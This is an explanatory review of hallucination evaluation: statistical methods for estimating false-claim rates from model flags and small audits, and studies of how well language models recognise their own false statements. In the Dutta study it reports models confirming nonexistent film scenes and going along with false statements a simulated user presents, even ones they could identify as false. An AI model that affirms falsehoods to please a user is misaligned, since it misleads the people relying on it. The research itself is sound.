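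Pinterest favours content with high risk scores when it samples, because a purely random sample would contain too few violations. It knows the probability of drawing each item and weights the results to correct for this. Dobi and colleagues stress that the risk scores affect only which items the system examines, not how it labels them. A badly chosen risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

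For model A's 1,000 claims, the 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 24%. More than nine tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged group, because that group is much larger and each checked claim in it represents more of the total. Ameur and colleagues' rule is to check each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, with a minimum rate so that no group goes unchecked. For model A, this means checking about 45 flagged claims and 197 unflagged ones. The interval would shrink only from ±3.8 to ±3.7 points, so the exact split matters little as long as the evaluator checks plenty of unflagged claims.

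Ameur and colleagues also compared random audits with borrowed error rates in a partly simulated test of four agents. Correcting with borrowed rates gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points and never put the agents in the right order in 250 attempts. With a random audit, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

An auditor could easily make the mistake of recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each new check and stopping once it looks decisive. When the researchers simulated 200 audits monitored this way, the interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of them. A wider interval designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%. An evaluator can use that wider interval or fix the sample size in advance.

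The other mistake is to treat related items as independent. The researchers simulated eight equally good systems working on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. The analysis found at least one nonexistent difference between systems in 18.8% of runs when it treated the tasks as independent, compared with 3.5% when it accounted for similarities between tasks from the same project. False claims can also cluster within an answer. A random sample of claims still gives a sound estimate for the answers at hand, but an evaluator who wants to predict the error rate of future answers should base the interval on the number of answers, not the number of claims.

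### Checking only the flagged claims

An evaluator with little time might check only flagged claims, since errors are easiest to find there. For model A, checking the 70 flagged claims would show that about 100 of the 140 flags are correct, so at least 10% of all claims are false. It would not show how many of the other 860 claims are false. If none were, the hallucination rate would be 10% and recall would be 100%, but if half were, the rate would be 53% and recall would be 19%.

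Researchers who screen papers for literature reviews have a version of this problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) measured how many of 316 eligible papers different human and AI workflows had found. The researchers had not established the final eligibility of every paper that the workflows rejected. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 papers that all four original workflows had passed over. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but the researchers could not judge the other two from their titles and abstracts. Any eligible paper that every workflow missed would be absent from the 316, so it would not lower any workflow's measured recall.

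Finding no errors in a random sample of unflagged claims limits how high the error rate among all unflagged claims could plausibly be, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. Suppose all 172 unflagged claims in the sample had been true. If 1.7% of the whole unflagged group were false, a random sample of 172 would still contain no false claims about 5% of the time. The evaluator could therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.7% of the group is false. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives approximately this upper limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

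For model A, 1.7% of 860 is about 15 claims. Together with the roughly 100 false claims among the flags, this would put the hallucination rate between 10% and 11.5% and recall at 87% or more, leaving aside the uncertainty about the flagged group. If a sample of only 20 unflagged claims contained no errors, up to 14% of the unflagged group, or 120 claims, could still be false, and recall could be as low as 45%.

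### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is another way to combine many flags with a few checks. It treats each flag as a rough prediction that a claim is false, then uses the checked claims to measure how far the predictions are off on average:

estimate = flag rate − average of (flag − truth) among the checked claims

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, while a false claim counts as 1 and a true claim as 0.

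Suppose model A flags 14% of its 1,000 claims, and the evaluator checks another 200 claims, chosen at random from those the model made on similar questions. Of these 200, the model flagged 34, of which 10 are true, and left 166 unflagged, of which 19 are false. The flag count is therefore too low by 19 − 10 = 9 claims in 200, or 4.5 percentage points. Adding this to the original 14% gives an estimated true rate of 18.5%.

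In the checked sample, 43 of the 200 claims are false, or 21.5%. But the model flagged 17% of this sample, compared with 14% of the larger set, so the sample probably contains a higher share of false claims than the larger set. PPI lowers the estimate by the full difference of three points, which is too much because many flags are on true claims. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts by a fraction of the difference, and the fraction is larger when the flags match the truth more closely. For model A the best fraction is about one half, which gives 20%.

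Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method, so we can compare the methods on the two example models. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, with 1,000 unchecked claims and 200 checked ones.

| Method | Model A (true rate 20%) | Model B (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 | ±6.0 |
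| PPI | ±5.6 | ±4.9 |
| Checked claims only, ignoring flags | ±5.5 | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 | ±3.4 |

An evaluator with 200 random checks would do better to ignore the flags than to use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which for model A requires estimating recall from about 40 false claims and then dividing by a J of 0.45. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples and for any imperfect detector better than chance, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. They also show that PPI++ with the best fraction has the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no flags. In large samples, this version of PPI++ is equivalent to the audit formula, which takes the share of false claims among flagged and unflagged claims and weights each by that group's share of all claims. With the flag rate of 14.5% across all 1,200 claims, the formula gives 0.145 × 24/34 + 0.855 × 19/166, which is also 20%.

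They then tested the methods on real votes in which people had chosen between an answer from Claude Opus 4 and one from another model. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, acted as judges. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes, about 40 to 50 in each comparison, to correct the judges' verdicts. The 90% intervals for Claude's share of the votes were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, whose widest interval excluded almost no possible share.

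An evaluator can apply Rogan–Gladen to a model without checking any of its claims, if there is good reason to think that recall and specificity carry over. PPI needs checked claims from the model under evaluation, but it works better when the flags are poor. As Fiedler points out, when J approaches zero, PPI++ gives the flags almost no weight and relies on the checked sample. The estimate can still be inaccurate. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

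When very few claims have been checked, restricting the possible values of recall and specificity can help. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the checked sample to set a plausible range for each, then find the rate of hallucinations or other failures that best fits all the data within those ranges. In their tests, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they grouped items by the judge's confidence and applied the method within each group. Wrong ranges introduce some bias, and collecting more data does not necessarily remove it. When failures are rare, a wrong range for specificity distorts the estimate most.

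### An audit of AI recommenders

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, August 2026) shows how these methods work on real hallucinations. Ravikumar asked four language models to recommend films from MovieLens, toys from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. For each of about 300 users per catalogue, a model received the user's 30 most recent interactions and listed ten recommendations, with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Any title not in the catalogue counted as a hallucination, even if the product existed elsewhere.

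Deciding whether a title is in a catalogue of 890,874 toys is difficult because models shorten names and use alternative titles, such as "Se7en" for a film listed as "Seven". A matching rule common in this field accepts a title if it contains all the words of a shorter catalogue entry. In a sample of Amazon recommendations, 93.8% were in the catalogue according to this rule, but only 48.9% were according to a human annotator. The apparent hallucination rate was therefore 6% by the rule and 51% by the annotator.

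Ravikumar instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each title with eight possible matches, and tested its judgments on 201 titles that the annotator had labelled. The model accepted 8 titles that were not in the catalogue and rejected 16 that were. These are false positives and false negatives respectively in the study, which treats membership in the catalogue as the positive result, but they are misses and false alarms when counting hallucinations. The model was wrong about 24 titles (12%), but the errors partly cancelled, so its hallucination rate for this sample was only 4 percentage points too high (8 in 201).

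The study selects its judge by this net error, which is reasonable when the aim is to estimate a rate. A judge with a small net error can still misjudge many individual titles, and its errors may not cancel out on other material. The judge's error rate was 2.3% on MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. A single annotator labelled the titles and could see the judge's verdicts while doing so, which may have increased their agreement.

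Based on the judge's verdicts, hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 2.7% on MovieLens, from 11.6% to 38.7% on Yelp, and from 49.3% to 61.0% on Amazon. Ravikumar then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. On Amazon, where the labels included 41 hallucinations and 37 genuine titles, the corrected rates ranged more widely, from 44.4% to 65.4%. On MovieLens, three of the four corrected rates were negative.

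The MovieLens labels included only three hallucinations, and the study attributes the failure to this. The judge flagged all three correctly, so its measured recall is 100%, but three successes in a row would not be surprising even if its true recall were 50%. The estimates went negative because of a single false alarm among the 40 genuine films, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the hallucination rate the judge gave for three of the models. The sampling may have made this worse. The study chose titles to label based on an initial judgment of whether each was in the catalogue, so the proportions in the labelled set may not match those in the full set.

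Estimates based directly on the human labels avoid negative rates and show how much uncertainty remains. The estimated hallucination rate is 51.1% on Amazon (interval 41.5% to 60.7%) and 1.2% on MovieLens (interval 0.6% to 7.2%).

The models' confidence was almost no help in finding hallucinations. Average confidence was between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of recommendations that were in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident on MovieLens and overconfident on Amazon. Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how well a recommendation suited the user, not whether the catalogue contained it.

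The study also tested discarding low-confidence recommendations, using four thresholds. The largest reduction in any hallucination rate was 1.65 points, and in 18 of 48 cases the remaining recommendations contained a higher share of hallucinations than before. With the strictest threshold, the rate for GPT-OSS-120B on Amazon fell from 61.0% to 59.4%. That threshold was meant to keep at least 80% of the genuine titles. If it kept exactly 80%, it discarded about 25% of the hallucinations and 20% of the genuine titles, so low confidence had a J of about 0.05 as a flag.

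## How well models pick out their own false statements

Ravikumar asked models for a confidence score, but a more direct test of self-checking is to ask a model whether a statement is true and compare its answer with the known one. In such tests, models have identified between about a fifth and nearly all of the false statements, depending heavily on the source of the statements and the model's knowledge of the subject.

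### Falsehoods made to order

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write their own test material. They started from 26,803 sentences that each state a known fact, such as one describing *NahooToo* as the second album by the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey. A model first paraphrased the sentence, keeping the key word "Scotland". It then replaced that word with another, here "Ireland", to make a plausible false sentence. Finally, it answered yes or no when asked whether each version contained misinformation. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that 99% of the sentences in each group were true or false as intended.

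Each model took the test twice, once giving an immediate verdict and once breaking the sentence into parts and checking each part before answering.

| Model | Recall, immediate | Recall, reasoning first | Precision, immediate | Precision, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

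Reasoning more than doubled the recall of the two OpenAI models, but they still missed about four in ten of their own false sentences and flagged more true ones than before. Since half of the sentences were false, we can calculate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's specificity fell from about 96% to 89%. Its Youden's index (J) rose from 0.18 to 0.47, so its flags became much more informative overall.

If 10% of the sentences were false instead of half, GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning would have a precision of about 37% at the same recall and specificity.

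Recall varied greatly by subject. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues also sorted the sentences into 20 groups by popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views for the two things each sentence connects. Recall tended to be higher in the more popular groups, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Averaging within groups hides the variation between individual sentences, so popularity probably predicts the result for a single sentence less well. The pattern makes sense, because a model needs to know something about a subject to notice that a statement about it is wrong. This is a bad sign for self-checking, since models are most likely to fabricate about obscure subjects.

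A falsehood that a model writes on request may be easier to catch than one it writes by mistake. To write the false sentence about Mounsey, the model changed a correct fact that it may well have already learned. When a model hallucinates, it often lacks the correct fact, and it may still lack it when it rereads the answer. Recall could therefore be much lower on spontaneous errors.

Kadotani and colleagues tried to show that the requested falsehoods resemble real hallucinations. They blanked out the altered word in each false sentence and had the model fill the gap. It supplied the same false word 3.17% of the time, while a random choice among 129 candidates, the typical number for one type of fact, would match 0.775% of the time. This is weak evidence, because any model that tends to produce plausible words would beat a random choice, and the model filled the gap with something else about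 97% of the time.

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do much better on a similar task. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had five models write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model then judged its own statements without seeing the labels. Excluding "I don't know" answers, the models' verdicts matched their labels between 91% and 99% of the time, and GPT-5 was the most consistent. These figures combine true and false statements, so they don't measure recall. The films and novels were also well known. No outside source confirmed the labels, so a model that made the same factual error both times would be scored as correct.

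GPT-5 judged statements about films that it had written on request with 98.9% accuracy, but it did far worse when a falsehood came up in conversation. After some small talk about a film, the researchers asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" GPT-5 confirmed such a scene for 46.1% of the films, although the researchers estimated that only 11.6% contain one. It therefore confirmed a nonexistent scene for at least a third of the films. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene for only 7.8%.

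Dutta and colleagues also had a simulated user present a model's own false statements back to it as favourite scenes. DeepSeek's model went along with 64.6% of the false statements about films, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7% and GPT-5 with 13.3%. Most of the statements that fooled a model were ones it had marked as false when asked to verify them. A model can therefore accept a falsehood that it is able to recognise when asked to check.

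### Falsehoods from someone else

A model can sometimes recognise a fact it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of NBA basketball games and separately had it judge a correct score and an altered one. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score only about 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If each rejection counts as a flag, its flags had a recall of 88% and a specificity of 80%.

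These results may not carry over to the model's own mistakes, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. When GPT-5.4 gets a score wrong by itself, the wrong score is one to which it assigned enough probability to write, so it may be harder for the model to reject than an arbitrary change. If the results did carry over, self-checking would be very useful.

The same study found that some falsehoods are harder to reject than others. The researchers asked models whether a song held a given position in the US singles chart in a given week. The wrong songs were either random ones from the top ten or songs that had held that position in a nearby week. The models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often, especially when they were only one week off. If a model's own errors are often near misses like these, tests with random errors will overestimate its recall.

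Davidson and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting made no meaningful difference to overall verification accuracy. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, so they caught fewer false statements (lower recall) but wrongly flagged fewer true ones (higher specificity). This need not conflict with the gains from reasoning that Kadotani and colleagues found, because they compared reasoning with an immediate yes or no, while GPT-5.4 already reasons a little at its low setting.

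### Confidence that runs the wrong way

A model can also report how sure it is instead of giving a verdict. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that this confidence can be worse than useless. They put 200 questions to four open models and asked them how confident they were in their answers. Half of the questions had answers and half did not, and they came in five kinds:

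- common facts, such as the capital of France
- true but surprising facts, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings
- plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never took place
- obvious inventions, such as an imaginary treaty
- unknowable matters, such as what is in the next room

The AUC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models gave a random wrong answer higher confidence than a random right one about 64% to 72% of the time, ignoring ties. They were most confident about plausible inventions, moderately confident about real facts, and least confident about unknowable matters.

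Someone could in principle reverse such a signal and trust the answers with the lowest confidence, which would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. This would only work on a similar mix of questions, because the mix may cause much of the inversion.

An AUC compares every right answer with every wrong one, even when they come from different kinds of question. Suppose a model answers 100 ordinary questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. On these questions its confidence is fairly useful, and a right answer outranks a wrong one 70% of the time. The model also describes 80 things that don't exist, with such assurance that a right answer outranks one of these inventions only 20% of the time. The overall AUC is

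(20 × 0.70 + 80 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.30

This AUC is within the range that Mason and Anand found, although the model's confidence is a reasonable guide on ordinary questions. A model whose confidence was inverted on every kind of question could have the same AUC. The main results combine all five kinds of question, so they are consistent with confidence being inverted on all of them or only on some.

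Correct refusals may also have lowered the AUC. The models' responses were right 75.8% of the time, counting a refusal as right when the question had no answer. Only half of the questions had answers, so the models must have correctly refused at least half of the rest. If a model refused a question and then reported low confidence, and the calculation counted the refusal as a right answer, this sensible behaviour would have made the model's confidence look inverted.

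The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mason and Anand also tested models with up to 671 billion parameters, but with a signal based on word probabilities instead of stated confidence. One of the four small models, Qwen3 4B, helped grade the answers. One author reviewed 80 of the grades and agreed with 75. The experiment is good evidence that a small model's confidence can be badly misleading when a question assumes something false. It doesn't establish that confidence is inverted on ordinary questions or in large models.

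### Checking one's own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The estimates were encouraging and improved with model size. They improved further when a model could see several of its own attempts at a question before judging one of them.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this kind of check on five small open models with two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge has difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. After a model chose an option, Phalod used a second prompt to ask whether the choice was correct, then measured how much more probable "True" was than "False" as the model's next word. The table gives the results for the standard wording of that prompt.

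| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC AUC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 60% | 0.886 | 53% | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 0.765 | 44% | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 0.759 | 47% | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.525 | 27% | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.463 | 40% | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check worked for the three models that got about half or more of the questions right. It was nearly useless for the two that got 28%, which is hardly better than guessing among four options. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the DeepSeek model is slightly larger than Qwen-7B.

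These results also help to interpret the inverted confidence that Mason and Anand found. TinyLlama's AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.363, which means its self-check tended to score false answers above true ones. This inversion can therefore happen without invented premises, at least in a very small model facing questions designed to mislead. Qwen-7B is about the same size as the models in Mason and Anand's experiment, but its AUC was well above 0.5 on both sets, so small size alone is not enough to cause an inversion. The comparison is loose because Phalod measured the probability of the word "True" instead of asking for a confidence level.

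To illustrate what an AUC means in practice, suppose Qwen-7B flagged the half of its answers with the lowest confidence. Based on Phalod's error rates for the other half, we calculate that the flags would catch 85% of its errors on ARC-Challenge and leave 73% of its correct answers unflagged. On TruthfulQA, they would catch 63% of its errors and leave 61% of its correct answers unflagged. Flagging half of the answers at random would catch 50% of the errors, so the self-check is only modestly better than chance on misconceptions. Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement, but cautions that the two sets of questions differ in several ways.

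Even the good result on ARC-Challenge may overstate how well models recognize their own errors. Phalod calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the question, averaged over its words or pieces of words, and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one. This method can pick an option that the model would not have chosen if asked directly. Such an error would be easy for the model to reject afterwards and would tell us little about the errors it makes in its own words.

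### Predicting success

Some researchers ask a model how confident it is before it attempts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't.

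These two findings are compatible because a model can rank tasks well while rating them all too highly. For example, a model might solve half of its tasks, estimating a 90% chance of success on each of those and 80% on each of the others. Its AUC would be 1, the best possible, even though its average estimate of 85% is far above its true success rate of 50%. Flagging estimates below 50% would catch none of the failures, but flagging those below 85% would catch them all. Such overconfidence leads to too few flags, but an evaluator who knows some of the results can correct this by raising the threshold. A low AUC is a worse problem because no threshold will separate the successes from the failures.

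In a second experiment, declining a task served as a flag. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs, one at a time. The model gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. They chose jobs that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, and it could see the results of its earlier attempts. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs, the ideal share. Its profits rose as it learned to decline more often, but its AUC did not improve, meaning that it got no better at recognising which jobs it would fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

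The third experiment comes closest to testing whether models can flag errors in finished work. Ten models worked on 499 software problems that required many steps, estimating their chances of success after each step and again after submitting a solution. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUC at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

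The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. In the first experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that generally more capable Claude models tended to do better, but they found no such trend among the Llama or GPT models. Failing to write a working program also differs from inventing a fact. A model might learn to recognise programming tasks that are too long or complicated for it and still be unable to notice that it has invented a book title.

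### Choosing among several answers

Some self-checking experiments use the task that *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes, in which a model must commit to one of several of its own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition in which every answer is an integer, so it is clear which answers are right.

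GPT-5.4-mini produced eight solutions to each problem. At least one was correct for 47 problems (54.7% of the total), but the model chose a correct one for only 36 (41.9%). According to Jain, the model recovered 36% of the possible gain from having eight attempts. If that gain is measured from the accuracy of a single attempt, single attempts were right about 35% of the time, and choosing added about seven percentage points.

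Jain found that the gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it was larger for the stronger of two models than for the weaker one, Gemini-3.5-flash, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger checker from another developer raised the score by 3.5 points, only three of the 86 problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, only two problems.

Choosing the best of several answers is a different skill from flagging wrong ones. For 39 of the 86 problems, all eight of GPT-5.4-mini's solutions were wrong. A model that must choose one solution per problem would be wrong on all 39, while a model that can flag could mark all eight solutions as doubtful. A model might choose well because it can tell which of its answers is most plausible, without being able to tell whether that answer is right.

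Conversely, a model could earn a high AUC across many questions just by recognising hard questions and giving low confidence to every answer to them. The answers it flagged would often be wrong, but this would not help it choose between two answers to the same question, since both would have the same low confidence. We therefore can't infer from Jain's result what share of its wrong answers GPT-5.4-mini would have flagged.

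### Abstention in newer models

Most of the available evidence on the strongest models of 2026 is about abstention. In the test with invented microbe names, none of the names are real, so a model's abstention rate is also its flag recall, which ranged from 8% to 99.5%. For the same reason, the test can't measure specificity.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for lowest hallucination rate. If we treat abstentions as flags, its hallucination rate of 63.6% means its recall is at most about 36%, while the two Gemini 4 versions, with a rate of 4%, have a recall of at most 96%. The true figures are lower if some of the withheld answers would have been correct.

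A comparison of two Claude models gives a rough idea of how many withheld answers would have been right. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and has a slightly lower net accuracy score. If this score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, the additional answers were wrong slightly more often than they were right. If the two models also have about the same knowledge and differ mainly in how often they abstain, Mythos 5 would have been right on nearly half of the questions that it declined and Mythos 5.1 answered.

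### The experiments side by side

The table gives recall or AUC where the study allows it and the nearest available measure otherwise.

| Study | Task | Models | Result | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadotani and colleagues | Judge true and false sentences that the model wrote on request | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B | Recall 22–52%, or 58–69% with reasoning | Known facts, which the model then altered |
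| Dutta and colleagues | Judge requested statements about films and novels | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek | Accuracy 91–99%, leaving out "I don't know" | The model's own earlier labels |
| Davidson and colleagues | Judge supplied basketball scores from around 2013 | GPT-5.4 | Recall 88% | Recorded scores |
| Mason and Anand | State confidence in answers to 200 questions, half of them unanswerable | Four open models, 4–8 billion parameters | AUC 0.28–0.36 | Known facts and deliberately unanswerable questions |
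| Phalod | Judge the model's own choice on ARC-Challenge | Five open models, 1–8 billion parameters | AUC 0.46–0.89 | Answer key |
| Phalod | Judge the model's own choice on TruthfulQA | The same five models | AUC 0.36–0.67 | Answer key |
| Barkan and colleagues | Predict success on programming tasks | Llama, GPT and Claude models | AUC above 0.5 for most | Whether the model solved the task |
| Jain | Choose among eight of the model's own answers | GPT-5.4-mini | Correct choice on 42% of problems; a correct answer was available on 55% | Official integer answers |

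## Why a fabrication can look right to the model that wrote it

A model without search can check its answer only against the memory that produced it. That memory may lack the right fact, or it may contain a wrong one that makes the error look correct.

Some fabrications are easier for a model to detect than others. Suppose we ask a model for the birthdays of Anna and Ben. It has no information about Anna's, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability and writes one of them. For Ben, it gives 90% of the probability to a single wrong date, perhaps because a more famous Ben was born on it. The model could in principle flag Anna's date as a guess, even without the correct date, because its probabilities were spread evenly. Ben's date lacks that sign of guessing, since the model gives it a high probability, as it would a fact.

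### Guesses and false associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) looks for this difference inside two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model completed 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago" because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. That association would help with a question about where he lived before becoming president, but here it produces an error.

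For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error depended heavily on what the model associated with the name. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were of this kind. The rest, like the guess about Anna, had little to do with the name.

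Existing detection methods, which use signals from inside the model, separated the guesses from Llama's correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. For the errors based on associations, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers also trained a model to refuse the questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. It then refused 82% of the questions that had led to guesses, but only 33% of those that had led to errors based on associations.

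False associations accounted for 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects, compared with about 1% on the least popular. Kadotani and colleagues found that models tend to catch more false sentences about popular subjects, but the errors that remain there may be unusually hard to detect.

The association errors resemble correct answers partly because the labelling rule selects errors that depend strongly on the name. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disrupted other parts of the computation, and found that those parts too mattered about as much for the association errors as for correct answers. The cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary, because guesses and firm errors are probably two ends of a scale.

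### Why pretrained models guess

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements after pretraining is at least about twice its error rate on a test of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They consider a finite set of plausible statements, of which some are valid and the others are errors. The training text contains only valid ones. The theorem uses these quantities:

- V and E are the numbers of valid statements and errors in the set.
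- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_test is the share of mistakes on the validity test. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half consists of errors picked uniformly at random. A simple classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it.
- δ is a calibration gap. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above that cut-off and how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

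The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 × err_test − V/E − δ

The proof treats the statements above and below the cut-off separately. Above the cut-off, the classifier accepts everything, so its only mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because the E equally likely errors make up half of it. The model writes each one with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its share of the test.

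Below the cut-off, the classifier rejects everything, so its mistakes there are the valid statements. Suppose these make up a share s of the training text, and therefore s/2 of the test. Allowing for the calibration gap, the model must write statements from below the cut-off with probability at least s − δ. Valid statements account for at most V/E of this, since there are at most V of them, each with probability at most 1/E. The remainder, at least s − V/E − δ, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

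For Anna's birthday, the theorem's lower limit is very close to the model's actual error rate. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, so it gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, and err_test is 1/2. The calibration gap is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

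For Ben, the limit is much weaker. The model gives 90% probability to one wrong date and splits the rest evenly among the other 364, so it is almost always wrong. But because its calibration gap is 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least 10%.

Ben's case also shows why a good result on the validity test doesn't guarantee good flags. The classifier rejects 363 of the 364 wrong dates, but it accepts the one the model writes 90% of the time. Used to flag the model's own answers, it would have a recall of about 10%.

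The theorem does not prove that a model must overlook its own errors. Suppose a model gives Clara's true birthday a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among the wrong dates. Half of its answers are wrong, yet the classifier would accept the right date and flag all the wrong ones. The classifier only applies a cut-off to the model's probabilities. Asking the model whether a statement is true is a different test, which could be more or less accurate.

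### Facts seen once

The same argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The model has had a chance to learn the facts that appear once in its training data, but the number of such facts indicates how many others are missing altogether. If many people turn up only once in a large sample, many others probably haven't turned up yet. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new, which is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays mentioned once, about 20% of further questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model that answers them will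 nearly always pick a wrong date.

In the formal version, the correct answer to each question is random and independent of the others, so no amount of cleverness can replace having seen it. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples about birthdays, s at 20% and no calibration gap, the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues show that an efficient learning method can achieve an error rate close to this minimum. They cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship.

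The theorem applies to pretrained models that are roughly calibrated, and a model can avoid the limit by abstaining. A model that answered every birthday question with "I don't know" would never state a wrong date. But it would be badly calibrated, because its training text does give dates, and δ would be large enough to make the limit meaningless. Kalai and colleagues think a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, though they argue that common scoring rules discourage it. Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough, because a calibrated model would abstain about as often as the text does, whether or not it knew the answer.

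The once-seen rule doesn't explain every fabrication either. Country capitals appear so often that the limit is uninformative, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, in reference lists, announcements and authors' web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles.

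### Certain and wrong

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put them in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a difficult test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and advises guessing instead of leaving an answer blank.

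Some of the answers became wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty about these in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word), the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain.

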